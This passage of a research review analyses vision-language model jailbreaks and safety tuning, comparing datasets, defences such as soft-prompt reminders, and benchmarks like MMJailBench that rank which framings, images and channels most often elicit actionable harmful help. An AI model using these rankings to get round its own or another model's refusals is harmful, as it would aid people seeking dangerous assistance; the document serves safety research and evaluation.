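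Zhang and colleagues had noticed that the easy questions typically began with "what" or "how", and they added the harder questions and the statements partly for variety, but this evidently wasn't enough. If GPT-4V usually preferred the cautious answer to "what" questions, then the word "what" predicts that the cautious answer will win, even though both answers in a pair belong to the same question. The reward model in PPO learns from the same pairs, so it can pick up the same association.

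Training on 30,000 samples also lowered the F1 score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, from 85.85 to 78.59 with DPO and to 82.81 with PPO. Models need this ability to correct false premises, so preference training for safety may make them slightly worse at correcting them.

### How much of the gain came from the data?

SPA-VL has about thirty times as many training samples as VLGuard, and the preference methods needed many of them. Zhang and colleagues found that training on 1,000 samples lowered the average rate on MM-SafetyBench only from 20.54% to 18.75%, with either DPO or PPO. With 5,000 samples, the rate was 4.46% for DPO and 10.27% for PPO. Chen and colleagues measured 0.60% on the same benchmark after tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard's roughly 3,000 pairs. The two studies used different judges and training settings, but their results give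 no sign that a preference pair improves safety more than a refusal example does.

DPO and PPO used the same data, so the data can't explain the gap between them. On AdvBench with the instruction to agree, DPO's rate was 40.00% after 5,000 samples and PPO's was 85.77%. After about 90,000 samples, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 0.00% and 2.12%. It was much larger with LoRA, where 30,000 samples brought DPO's rate to 0.00% but PPO's only to 85.00%. The learning rates also differed, so the gap may not be due to the methods themselves.

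In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the method (DPO) and the number of samples (about 10,000) the same but changed which models had written the answers:

| Source of the answers | AdvBench with an instruction to agree | MM-SafetyBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Three safest models | 65.38% | 9.67% |
| Five relatively safe models | 35.00% | 6.55% |
| Five least safe models | 60.77% | 6.70% |
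| All twelve | 6.54% | 2.53% |

The number of sources can't fully explain the results, because the two groups of five performed very differently on AdvBench. Using all twelve probably also produced more pairs that clearly contrasted a good answer with a bad one. Whatever the cause, changing the answers shifted the AdvBench rate by almost 60 percentage points while the training signal stayed the same.

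Varying the prompts had a smaller effect. Training only on easy questions left the AdvBench rate at 24.04%, compared with 6.54% for a mixture of all three prompt types. Training only on statements did about as well, at 5.00%.

Zhang and colleagues did not include a model trained only to imitate the chosen answers, so their experiments can't show whether preference training beats supervised tuning on the same data.

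### Reasoning about what two images imply

Some requests are dangerous only when their images and text are taken together. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Multi-Image Safety dataset (MIS), which is built around such cases. Each prompt has two images and a question about how they relate. For instance, images of a camera and a bedroom are harmless separately but together can imply secret filming.

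MIS has about 4,000 training examples and 2,185 test prompts. The typed text shows dangerous intent in the training examples but is neutral in the test prompts. In the 510 hardest test prompts, neither image is harmful by itself. A large open model, InternVL2.5-78B, wrote the reference answers, which identify what is in both images, explain the risk and then respond safely. Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary examples to the training mixture.

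They also rewrote the answers to VLGuard's harmful prompts as short explanations of why each prompt was unsafe. The table shows attack success rates on the hardest MIS prompts for three open models from 2024.

| Model | Untuned | Tuned on VLGuard with reasoning | Tuned on MIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 89.41% | 22.16% | 1.76% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 93.92% | 27.25% | 1.57% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 79.40% | 15.89% | 0.78% |

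VLGuard contains only single images, yet tuning on it with reasoning answers reduced the failure rate on these two-image prompts by 71% to 80% in relative terms, which is substantial transfer to an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The near-zero rates after MIS tuning are weaker evidence of transfer because the same procedure produced both the training and the test prompts. The untuned commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also from 2024, failed on 65.29% and 39.41% of the hardest prompts.

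Prompting a model to reason was much less effective than training it to. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to think step by step raised its attack success rate on the easier MIS prompts from 90.03% to 95.88%. Telling it to assess safety first lowered the rate only to 70.57%. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model that fails to recognise the danger may use the extra reasoning to write a more detailed harmful answer.

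#### Results on single images

MIS tuning had little advantage over VLGuard with reasoning on familiar single-image tests. For InternVL2.5-8B, another open model from 2024, both gave an attack success rate of 0.60% on FigStep. The rates for MIS and VLGuard with reasoning were 3.21% and 3.67% on the JailBreakV prompts, and 0.54% and 0.66% on MM-SafetyBench. The MM-SafetyBench comparison favours MIS, however, because MIS includes harmful elements extracted from that benchmark, as well as from AdvBench, SPA-VL and other sources.

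SIUO is a better test of the claim about reasoning. Each of its 167 prompts pairs safe text with a safe image, but an obvious answer would be unsafe. InternVL2.5-8B answered 71.26% of them safely after MIS tuning and 64.23% after tuning on VLGuard with reasoning. For MiniCPM-V 2.6, however, VLGuard did better, with 49.70% against 38.32%, so multi-image training doesn't always improve judgement on single images.

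MIS tuning transferred less well to text-only attacks. On AdvBench requests with adversarial suffixes, it lowered InternVL2.5-8B's rate from 21.34% to 8.07%, a relative reduction of 62%. Ding and colleagues also removed privacy and self-harm from the training set and report that the protection still extended to both topics.

They present the effect on ordinary ability as a further benefit. InternVL2.5-8B's average on five general benchmarks rose from 60.47% to 61.30%, but almost all of the gain came from the 500 ordinary examples. Without them, the average was 60.53%. The safety examples didn't noticeably improve general ability, but they didn't visibly reduce it either, which is unusual for safety tuning.

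### The same prompts with different answers

MIS differs from VLGuard in both its prompts and its answers, so comparing the two datasets can't show which difference matters. Two of Ding and colleagues' comparisons keep the training prompts fixed and change only the reference answers. One compares VLGuard's original refusals with reasoning answers. The other compares MIS's reasoning answers with versions that GPT-4o rewrote to begin with "I'm sorry".

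The clearest results come from MSSBench, which pairs each harmless-looking request with two images. The request is safe to answer with one image, but the other shows a situation that makes it dangerous, and the model should point this out.

| Model and training prompts | Reference answers | Attack success | Correct in safe situations | Correct in unsafe situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, VLGuard | Refusals | 0.00% (FigStep) | 63.33% | 60.33% |
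| InternVL2.5-8B, VLGuard | Reasoning | 0.60% (FigStep) | 88.33% | 35.44% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VLGuard | Refusals | 0.00% (FigStep) | 64.37% | 62.07% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VLGuard | Reasoning | 0.20% (FigStep) | 91.19% | 22.99% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, VLGuard | Refusals | 5.40% (FigStep) | 78.67% | 30.33% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, VLGuard | Reasoning | 4.80% (FigStep) | 97.67% | 28.67% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, MIS | "I'm sorry" | 0.00% (hardest MIS) | 43.67% | 72.67% |
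| InternVL2.5-8B, MIS | Reasoning | 0.20% (hardest MIS) | 87.67% | 40.00% |

Changing the answers hardly affected attack success in any of the four pairs, but the models with reasoning answers handled harmless requests much better. On SIUO, the two MIS versions scored almost the same, at 71.26% with reasoning and 68.26% with "I'm sorry", a difference of five test cases.

Reasoning also made the models miss more of the dangerous situations, so part of its effect was to make them less cautious. A model that ignored the image would treat both versions of a request alike, and its two accuracies would add up to 100%. The margin above 100 is how much more often a model raises a concern in the dangerous situation than in the safe one. For InternVL2.5-8B on VLGuard, this margin was 24 points whether the model was tuned on reasoning or on refusals. The model tuned on refusals was therefore using the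 image to some extent, although Ding and colleagues describe it as refusing most images indiscriminately. For Qwen2-VL-7B, refusals gave a larger margin than reasoning (26 points against 14).

In the other two pairs, the margin was higher with reasoning, rising from 16 to 28 points on MIS and from 9 to 26 for MiMo-VL-7B-RL. MiMo, a 2025 reasoning model, writes out a thought process before its answer, and Ding and colleagues put a generated thought process before the reference answers in both versions. MiMo's margin was 16 before tuning, so tuning on refusals had made it worse at telling the situations apart.

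The judge also counted some harmless answers as errors. When given a picture of a young child and asked for tennis tips, the MIS-tuned model gave the tips and recommended protective gear. The judge marked the safety advice as a mistake.

Training on reasoning answers also preserved ordinary ability better than training on refusals, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on a benchmark of multi-image questions fell from 62.90% to 45.79% with refusals and to 61.75% with reasoning. Ding and colleagues took the refusal version from another team, so its training settings may have been different. When they trained both versions of InternVL2.5-8B with the same learning rate and number of passes, the scores were 58.68% with refusals and 59.67% with reasoning.

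The evidence therefore suggests that protection comes mainly from the training data, and that the form of the answer is an important reason why a protected model stays useful. When Ding and colleagues replaced the MIS training images with typed descriptions of the same requests, InternVL2.5-8B failed on 40.39% of the hardest MIS prompts, compared with 0.20% after training with the images. This effect was larger than that of any change to the answers.

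This conclusion is limited to the attacks tested. Attack success was near zero for both kinds of answer, so the tests can't measure any difference in how firmly the model refuses. Ding and colleagues did not apply targeted rewordings or attacks optimised against the tuned models, the tests that exposed VLGuard's weaknesses. There is even less evidence for reinforcement learning, which beat supervised tuning on conflicts between image and text, but only on held-out questions from the same dataset.

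### A reminder in the middle of the answer

A lighter method leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) noticed that jailbroken models often give harmful instructions and then add that the activity is dangerous or illegal. They call this "delayed safety awareness" and offer two explanations. The first is that once an answer has begun, each new token tends to continue in the same direction. The second is that as the model writes, it turns some of the image's content into text, where it can detect the harm more easily.

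Their remedy is a soft prompt, a few learned vectors that the system inserts into the unfinished answer. The later conference version, *SafetyReminder* by Tang, Xin and colleagues, uses four vectors. After every 16 tokens, the system adds them temporarily while a small classifier scores the model's internal state. If the score is above 0.8, the vectors stay and steer the model towards a refusal. Otherwise the system removes them and the answer continues.

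Training used only 512 examples. The 256 harmful ones came from SPA-VL, and each contained the beginning of a harmful answer, followed by the soft prompt and a reference refusal. On the ordinary examples, the model learned to continue as if the soft prompt had not been inserted. The table shows attack success rates before and after adding the defence.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
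| SPA-VL test set | 45.6% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 0.4% |
| FigStep (typographic) | 74.9% → 2.6% | 26.6% → 0.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2% → 12.7% | 13.2% → 1.3% |
| ImgJP (optimised image) | 86.6% → 4.4% | 97.4% → 8.0% |
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 94.0% → 5.0% | 79.0% → 9.0% |
| BAP (optimised image and reworded text) | 97.0% → 4.0% | 82.0% → 9.0% |

Only the first row resembles the training data. A plausible reason for such broad transfer is that all these attacks have to end in a harmful answer, and a check on the answer depends less on how the prompt was worded or whether it arrived as text or an image.

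However, the model still learns mostly by imitating refusals. When Tang and colleagues removed the loss that teaches the model what to write, the attack success rate averaged 74.7% across four tests, slightly below the 78.4% with no defence. The average was 19.7% when they removed only the classifier's part of the loss, and 6.2% with the complete method. An ordinary refusal can evidently transfer well if the model learns to produce it partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start.

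Refusals on MM-Vet's ordinary questions rose only from 2.3% to 3.7% for LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% for Qwen, and accuracy barely changed. MM-Vet doesn't focus on harmless requests that look alarming, so over-refusal could be worse than these figures suggest.

Tang and colleagues did not include a safety fine-tuned model in their comparison. Yin and colleagues found a GCG success rate of 79% against LLaVA-1.5-7B tuned on VLGuard, far above Tang and colleagues' 5%, but they computed their suffix on the defended model. Tang and colleagues don't say whether their searches took the soft prompt and the classifier into account. If the searches didn't, an attacker who also tried to keep the classifier's score below 0.8 might succeed much more often.

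## Which changes to a prompt weaken current models most?

Nearly all the tuning experiments have used small open models, because outside researchers can't retrain a model like GPT-5 or Claude. They can still change the prompt and see when a newer model stops refusing. Wang and colleagues did this with MMJailBench, which they released in August 2026 and ran on 16 vision-language models from 2025 and early 2026.

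### Separating the parts of an attack

In most benchmarks, each harmful request comes in one fixed form. Suppose the fraud requests are all stories with a picture, and the weapons requests are all plain typed questions. If a model fails more often on fraud, the cause could be the topic, the story or the picture. MMJailBench avoids this problem by combining every request with every form. It has 272 harmful requests, six framings, five kinds of accompanying image and two channels (typed text and writing in an image), which gives

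272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 prompts for each model.

To find the effect of one framing, Wang and colleagues average over everything else:

rate(t) = average of J(h, t, v, c) over all requests h, image types v and channels c,

where t is the framing and J is the judge's mark, here 1 only if the answer gives actionable help. Each framing's rate comes from 2,720 prompts, with the same requests, image types and channels for all six. A difference between two framings therefore can't arise because one of them had easier requests. The design could also reveal combined effects, such as whether an official-looking document helps an attacker more in a story than in an academic question, but the published results mostly treat one factor at a time.

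The average attack success rate was 2.17% for GPT-5, 8.96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.50% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 also judged the answers, so its own rate would be too low if it were lenient towards itself. Its judgements agreed closely with those of human experts, and the success rates based on the two sets of judgements were within 0.3 percentage points of each other, but Wang and colleagues don't give a separate comparison for GPT-5's own answers.

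Every MMJailBench prompt is harmful, so a low rate could partly reflect over-refusal.

### The same request in six framings

The table shows attack success rates by framing. The averages are calculated from the 16 models' individual results.

| Framing | Average of 16 models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 64.4% | 0.44% | 10.00% | 62.87% | 96.29% |
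| Structure to complete | 60.0% | 8.82% | 32.13% | 50.88% | 93.86% |
| Academic analysis | 57.3% | 0.74% | 5.40% | 34.96% | 84.67% |
| Code | 37.4% | 0.85% | 2.54% | 9.60% | 80.55% |
| Safety-oriented rationale | 31.7% | 1.88% | 3.27% | 18.97% | 33.71% |
| Assigned system role | 23.0% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 3.20% | 79.56% |

The gap between the most and least effective framings averages 41 points. Stories were the most effective framing for eight of the 16 models, but they hardly ever worked on GPT-5. GPT-5 and Claude, the two most resistant models, were most vulnerable to requests to complete a structure with several stages or sections, which account for about 69% of GPT-5's harmful answers and 60% of Claude's.

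Only actionable answers count as successes, so part of the gap may arise because framings with several stages encourage step-by-step detail. A model could comply equally often with two framings but give usable instructions in response to only one.

Two open models show the clearest signs of relying on surface features. InternVL3-8B gave harmful help on 88.42% of the prompts framed as stories but only 0.07% of those with an assigned role. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate was 91.43% with academic framing and 0.66% with an assigned role. The underlying requests were identical, so a model that refused because the requests were harmful should have refused many more of the story and academic prompts. Both models were probably reacting to the form of the role prompts, though some of their answers may have been harmless without being refusals. Testing harmless requests in the same form would show whether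 the models refuse those too.

#### Does framing matter more than the request itself?

For 14 of the 16 models, success rates vary more across requests than across framings, as measured by the range, the difference between the highest and lowest success rates within a factor. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the range is 55.0 points across requests and 32.1 across framings. Only InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have a larger range across framings. Wang and colleagues use the same measure but conclude that framing causes the largest variation of any factor.

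Comparing these ranges isn't fair either, because the highest and lowest of 272 values will usually be further apart than those of six. Each request's rate also depends on only 60 prompts, so chance affects it more. If every prompt had an independent 50% chance of success, the measured rates would still range over about 37 points across the 272 requests, but only between 2 and 3 points across the six framings.

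For 14 of the 16 models, success rates have a wider range across framings than across the nine harm topics. The exceptions are Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-Plus. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, success rates range from 24.90% on sexual content to 84.00% on economic harm.

Framing therefore seems to matter more than the broad topic for most models. We can't conclude that it matters more than the particular request, because averaging over a topic removes the differences between its requests. A better comparison would use the share of total variance each factor explains, minus the share expected by chance.

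#### How much can harmless rewording do?

MMJailBench uses one template for each framing, so its rate for stories covers only one way of asking for a story, and another template might give a higher or lower rate. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) gives some idea of how much ordinary wording can matter. It varied the instructions for three multiple-choice benchmarks in 61 ways, such as changing the layout, length or tone, but kept the images, questions and answer options the same. It tested ten models, and the newest commercial ones were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024.

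Minor changes in wording and structure moved accuracy by up to 15%, but the typical effect was much smaller. Ismithdeen and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of accuracy within each of 15 categories of instruction, and the median across models and categories was 0.78 points. The two commercial models were above this median in every category. Ismithdeen and colleagues attribute this greater sensitivity to more extensive instruction tuning, which makes a model respond to details that another model would ignore. If so, some of this training also makes a model more dependent on how people phrase instructions.

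A 41-point gap between framings is much larger than these effects, so small accidents of wording are unlikely to explain all of it. The six-point difference between code and safety-oriented prompts is less reliable, since another pair of templates might reverse it. The comparison is rough because choosing the right option and refusing a harmful request are different tasks. To measure the effect of wording directly, researchers could write several templates for each framing and compare variation within framings with variation between them.

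### What an image adds

MMJailBench has five types of relevant image: dangers, work scenes, professional roles, identity credentials and authorisation documents. Wang and colleagues also tested prompts with irrelevant images and with no image.

| Accompanying image | Attack success rate | Change from no image |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.73% | +12.96 points |
| Identity credential | 45.24% | +10.47 |
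| Work scene | 44.87% | +10.10 |
| Professional role | 43.60% | +8.83 |
| Danger | 43.22% | +8.45 |
| Blank | 36.96% | +2.19 |
| Random noise | 35.53% | +0.76 |
| Nature photograph | 35.49% | +0.72 |
| None | 34.77% | – |

An irrelevant image made little difference on average, so an image's content matters more than its presence. An empty image can still strongly affect individual models, as it did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tests by Zhang, Feng and colleagues.

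Most of the increase in success rate doesn't depend on any sign of authority, though Wang and colleagues may be right to suggest that documents and credentials make a request look legitimate. A picture of danger, which ought to make a model more careful, raised the rate by 8.45 points. Relevant pictures may also raise it by giving the model details to build an answer around.

The extra effect of authority is small and somewhat uncertain. In the table, the authorisation document scores 4.5 points higher than the picture of danger, but the individual models' results average 46.73% for the document and 45.28% for danger, a gap of 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The document was the most effective of the five image types for eight models but the least effective for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't follow the general pattern, since its success rate was relatively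 high with no image.

To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues compared Gemma-3-12B's internal states when given authorisation documents and when given pictures of danger. The difference grew in the later layers and appeared across all nine harm topics. The model's attention to the words that named the harm was also lower with a document. These findings fit the idea that the document draws the model's attention away from the harmful purpose, but such different pictures should produce different internal states anyway. A stronger test would alter the state associated with documents and check whether the refusals return.

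#### Writing in images is no longer an easy way in

Typographic prompts worked very well on older models such as LLaVA-1.5. In MMJailBench, however, instructions succeeded less often when written in an image (40.59%) than when typed as text (50.70%). Poor reading explains little of this gap. Models misunderstood 4.14% of the instructions in images and 0.37% of the typed ones, but with those cases excluded, the success rates are still 42.34% and 50.89%.

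Three models account for most of the difference. The two channels were 50.5 points apart for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, 34.6 for Kimi K2.5 and 34.3 for Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues don't say which channel had the advantage for each model, but we can work it out for these three. Across all 16 models, the gaps total 212.5 points regardless of direction, and the net advantage of typed text totals about 162. Gaps in the opposite direction must therefore total about 25 points. Each of the three large gaps is bigger than that, so typed text must have had the advantage in all three.

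Without these three models, the average advantage of typed text falls from 10 points to about 3. The same arithmetic shows that at least two of the other models were more vulnerable to writing in images, since none of them has a gap of 25 points.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones on typographic prompts. FigStep moves a harmful request into an image without any story or academic framing. In MMJailBench, the request already has a framing that often overcomes the model's refusal, so moving it into an image may have little further effect.

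### Disguised content and distracting images

MMJailBench leaves every request readable. OmniSafeBench-MM, the benchmark of published attack methods by Jia and colleagues, includes several that disguise the request or distract the model from it. These are the attack success rates for five commercial models from 2025:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash |
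|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML (disguised or encoded content) | 15.27% | 7.53% | 50.67% | 52.20% | 28.33% |
| CS-DJ (distracting images) | 9.73% | 14.27% | 32.00% | 23.40% | 47.53% |
| HIMRD (aim split between image and text) | 5.13% | 0.53% | 30.60% | 17.40% | 33.13% |
| JOOD (unusual image alterations) | 4.93% | 1.40% | 21.40% | 9.73% | 30.20% |
| QR-Attack (harmful subject in a picture) | 5.14% | 2.87% | 24.22% | 9.27% | 31.42% |
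| FigStep (typographic prompts) | 4.20% | 4.20% | 15.80% | 13.87% | 24.33% |

For every model, either disguised content or distracting images worked best. FigStep, an older typographic attack, was the least effective on three of the five models, and it alone had the lowest success rate on GPT-5. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how these models will handle newer methods.

GPT-5's 15.27% on MML is also well above 8.82%, its highest rate under any MMJailBench framing. This shows that the 2.17% average isn't an upper limit, but it doesn't prove that disguise is the greater weakness, because the two tests have different requests and scoring rules. By contrast, Qwen3-VL-Plus's MMJailBench average of 62.02% is higher than its rate for any attack in the table.

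GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to resist attacks in different ways. FigStep succeeded equally often on both, but GPT-5's answers scored 3.70 out of 5 for detail and Claude's scored 1.50. Average harmfulness was low for both, at 1.76 out of 10 for GPT-5 and 2.01 for Claude. This suggests that GPT-5 tends to write a substantial but harmless answer while Claude tends to refuse briefly, so counting refusals would make GPT-5 look less safe than it is.

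### Can safety tuning take the credit?

Neither benchmark can show that better safety tuning explains the low rates of GPT-5 and Claude. Their developers don't publish matched versions of a model with and without safety tuning, which researchers can create for LLaVA. Differences between finished models may also come from their original training data, their ability to reason about a request, or filters that run outside the model.

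Filters alone can greatly change an attack's success rate. Jia and colleagues tested several with GPT-4o. QGuard, which screens prompts, cut the MML attack's success rate from 56.60% to 0.13%, while LlavaGuard left it at 56.27%. Both benchmarks tested commercial models through the developers' own services, so outsiders can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the model rather than from filters.

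Comparing models from the same developer doesn't solve the problem. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average rate of 59.48% in MMJailBench, while its successor of similar size, Qwen3-VL-8B, had 19.84%. Much else changed between the two models, so the drop may not reflect better safety training. Qwen3-VL-Plus, from the same generation as the 8B model, had a rate of 62.02%.

#### What OpenAI reports about its newer models

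OpenAI has published a safety report, called a system card, with each model it has released since GPT-5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a test in which text and an image together make a forbidden request. The table shows the published scores converted to the share of unsafe answers. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Topic | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
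|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extremism | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Self-harm | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Erotic content | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The rates are low but show no steady improvement. OpenAI says the small declines are not statistically significant. Repeated measurements of the same model also vary. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the hate prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), and to 0.1% when OpenAI reported on it again in July.

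MMJailBench found the greatest weakness outside these four topics. Averaged over its 16 models, attacks succeeded on 58% of prompts about fraud and 56% of those about malware and hacking, compared with roughly 36% for hate speech and extremism, 36% for suicide and self-harm, and 27% for sexual content. OpenAI used to run image tests for illicit behaviour and attack planning as well, but dropped them from the April report because, it said, its general tests of forbidden content already cover those harms. OpenAI doesn't say whether those general tests include images, which matters because a relevant picture can weaken a refusal.

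OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same image tests. OpenAI also tested transfer more directly. After training Astra to resist jailbreaks, it tested the model on a fixed set of prompts about biological risks, violence and cybersecurity, half of which came from an automated attacker that had not supplied any training data. In a second test, attackers unlike those used in training could adapt to Astra's answers over several turns, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

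OpenAI takes these results as evidence that the robustness generalises. The tests ran without the filters that protect the public service, so filters don't explain the results. The fixed prompts give Astra an advantage over its predecessors, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat earlier GPT models. The adaptive test is more convincing on this point. However, OpenAI doesn't mention images in either test, and it doesn't compare Astra with a version that lacked the new robustness training.
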